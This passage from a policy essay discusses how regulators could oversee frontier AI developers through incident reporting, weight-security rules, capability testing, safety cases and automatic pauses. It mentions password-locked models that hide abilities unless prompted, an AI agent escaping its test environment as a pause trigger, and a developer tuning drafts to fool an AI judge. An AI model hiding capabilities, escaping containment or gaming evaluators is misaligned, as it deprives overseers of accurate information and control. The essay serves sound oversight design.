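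| Stop when necessary | Events that cause an automatic pause | Whether it is safe to restart |

### Reporting incidents

A reporting duty works best as a rule, as long as the trigger is an observable event. A developer could have to report whenever an AI agent gains access to a computer it had no permission to use, even if no one is harmed. The deadline should run from when an employee first sees the evidence, not from when lawyers decide what it means.

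A defensive company might respond to a reporting requirement by keeping fewer logs, since staff cannot report what they never see. Another might send hundreds of trivial reports so that nobody can accuse it of hiding an event. The regulator could prevent the first response by requiring developers to keep certain logs and by inspecting a sample of them. It could discourage the second by asking for a very short initial notice and requesting a full report only when the event looks important.

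Developers should also be safer reporting a problem than staying silent about it. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems to a NASA-run system. If a pilot breaks a flying rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty. AI developers could get similar protection for prompt reports, but they would still have to pay for any damage and would face much heavier penalties for concealing problems.

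### Protecting the model from theft

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone who steals them can use the model without its safeguards, for a fraction of what it cost to train. Experts know a lot about ordinary security but less about attacks unique to AI.

Some minimum controls are clear enough to write as rules, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the system. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and no more than one megabyte can leave each second, a thief would need about 23 days to send them out, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data this way. But such a limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so the developer also needs a general duty to protect the weights from likely attackers.

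Under the rules, a defensive developer will collect certificates. Under the principle, it may decide that it isn't responsible for attackers it cannot stop, much as Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025. It is harder to use paperwork to pass a test that involves a realistic attack. In the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, launched in 2014, specialists attack financial firms' live systems using the methods of real attackers. An AI regulator could have similar teams try to steal a dummy file from a developer. The regulator would choose the type of attacker and receive the results directly.

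### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The law can require developers to test a model for certain dangers, both at set points in training and before staff use it extensively, and to involve outsiders in the testing. It should not prescribe the test itself, because developers would learn to pass it.

Test results depend heavily on the testers' effort. A model may fail a task when it is simply asked a question, but succeed once testers give it tools, better instructions or some extra training. Schuett and colleagues call this process elicitation and say it can greatly improve results. A developer that would rather not find a dangerous ability can comply with almost any fixed procedure while making only a weak attempt at elicitation. The principle should therefore require a serious attempt to find out what the model can do.

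Regulators can check how well a developer's test team finds hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to show their full ability only when the prompt contained a password. A regulator could give the team models like these and count how many of the hidden abilities it found.

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and the team reports that it found none. If the team usually finds 60% of hidden abilities, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to

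(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9%

If the team usually finds 95%, the chance falls to about 1%. This assumes that the team never reports an ability the model lacks, and that the prepared models represent real ones well, which is far from certain. But the exercise would give the developer a reason to hire people who find problems, rather than a famous firm that will run a narrow test.

### Judging whether safeguards are adequate

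Regulators cannot yet write a rule that specifies which safeguards are enough, so the duty to have adequate safeguards has to be stated as a principle. The developer would argue in a safety case that its safeguards are adequate, and an official would accept the case, reject it or ask for changes.

Defensive developers will probably write too much. They may also copy what officials accepted before, or add safeguards that impress inspectors but do little else. Haddon-Cave's remedies for military safety cases, such as keeping them short and writing them in-house, would help too. The regulator could ask for a second document in which a separate team argues that the safeguards will fail. It should also say clearly when a developer has done enough, so the company does not keep adding precautions out of fear.

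Officials short of time may be tempted to have an AI model read these documents for them. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how well AI models judged whether financial promotions complied with British principles. The best model was right 74% of the time on the Consumer Duty. Its accuracy dropped to 27% on non-compliant promotions with added reassurances, such as a statement that the client could absorb a total loss.

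The experiment had only 28 doctored promotions across two principles, and Sarkar alone set the labelling standards, so the exact figures mean little. The same judge still got 92% of the doctored cases right on the principle that promotions must be fair, clear and not misleading. The weakness could nevertheless be serious in a safety case, because a developer could run the same judge on its drafts and keep whichever reassuring sentences improved the score, without changing any safeguards. Officials might still use an AI model to find passages that deserve attention, as long as a person makes the decision and checks important claims against the system itself.

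### Deciding when to stop

The commercial pressure to continue favours a rule, but nobody knows which level of capability should trigger it.

A regulator could avoid the problem by treating stopping and restarting differently. The affected training run or model would pause automatically for a short time after certain observable events, such as an agent's escape from its test environment, a monitoring failure, or a missed test. To restart it, the developer would have to show that it understood what had happened and had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

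The pauses would have to be cheap enough for people to tolerate false alarms. Suppose a three-day pause costs $20 million a day, or $60 million in total. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, the rule saves money overall as long as at least one pause in 16 prevents one. If false alarms are much more common than that, the regulator should narrow the triggers, though preventing a disaster that would kill many people would justify far more false alarms.

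A defensive developer might reclassify an escape as a routine fault or make its monitoring less sensitive. It might also pause public access to a model but let its own staff keep using it. The rule should therefore cover internal use, and the regulator should receive some alarms directly from the monitoring system. Trained employees should also be able to start a pause, as workers' representatives can in New Zealand's coal mines, and should be protected from dismissal if they are wrong.

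Such a rule would also have to bind every frontier developer, to meet Kaplan's objection to pausing alone.
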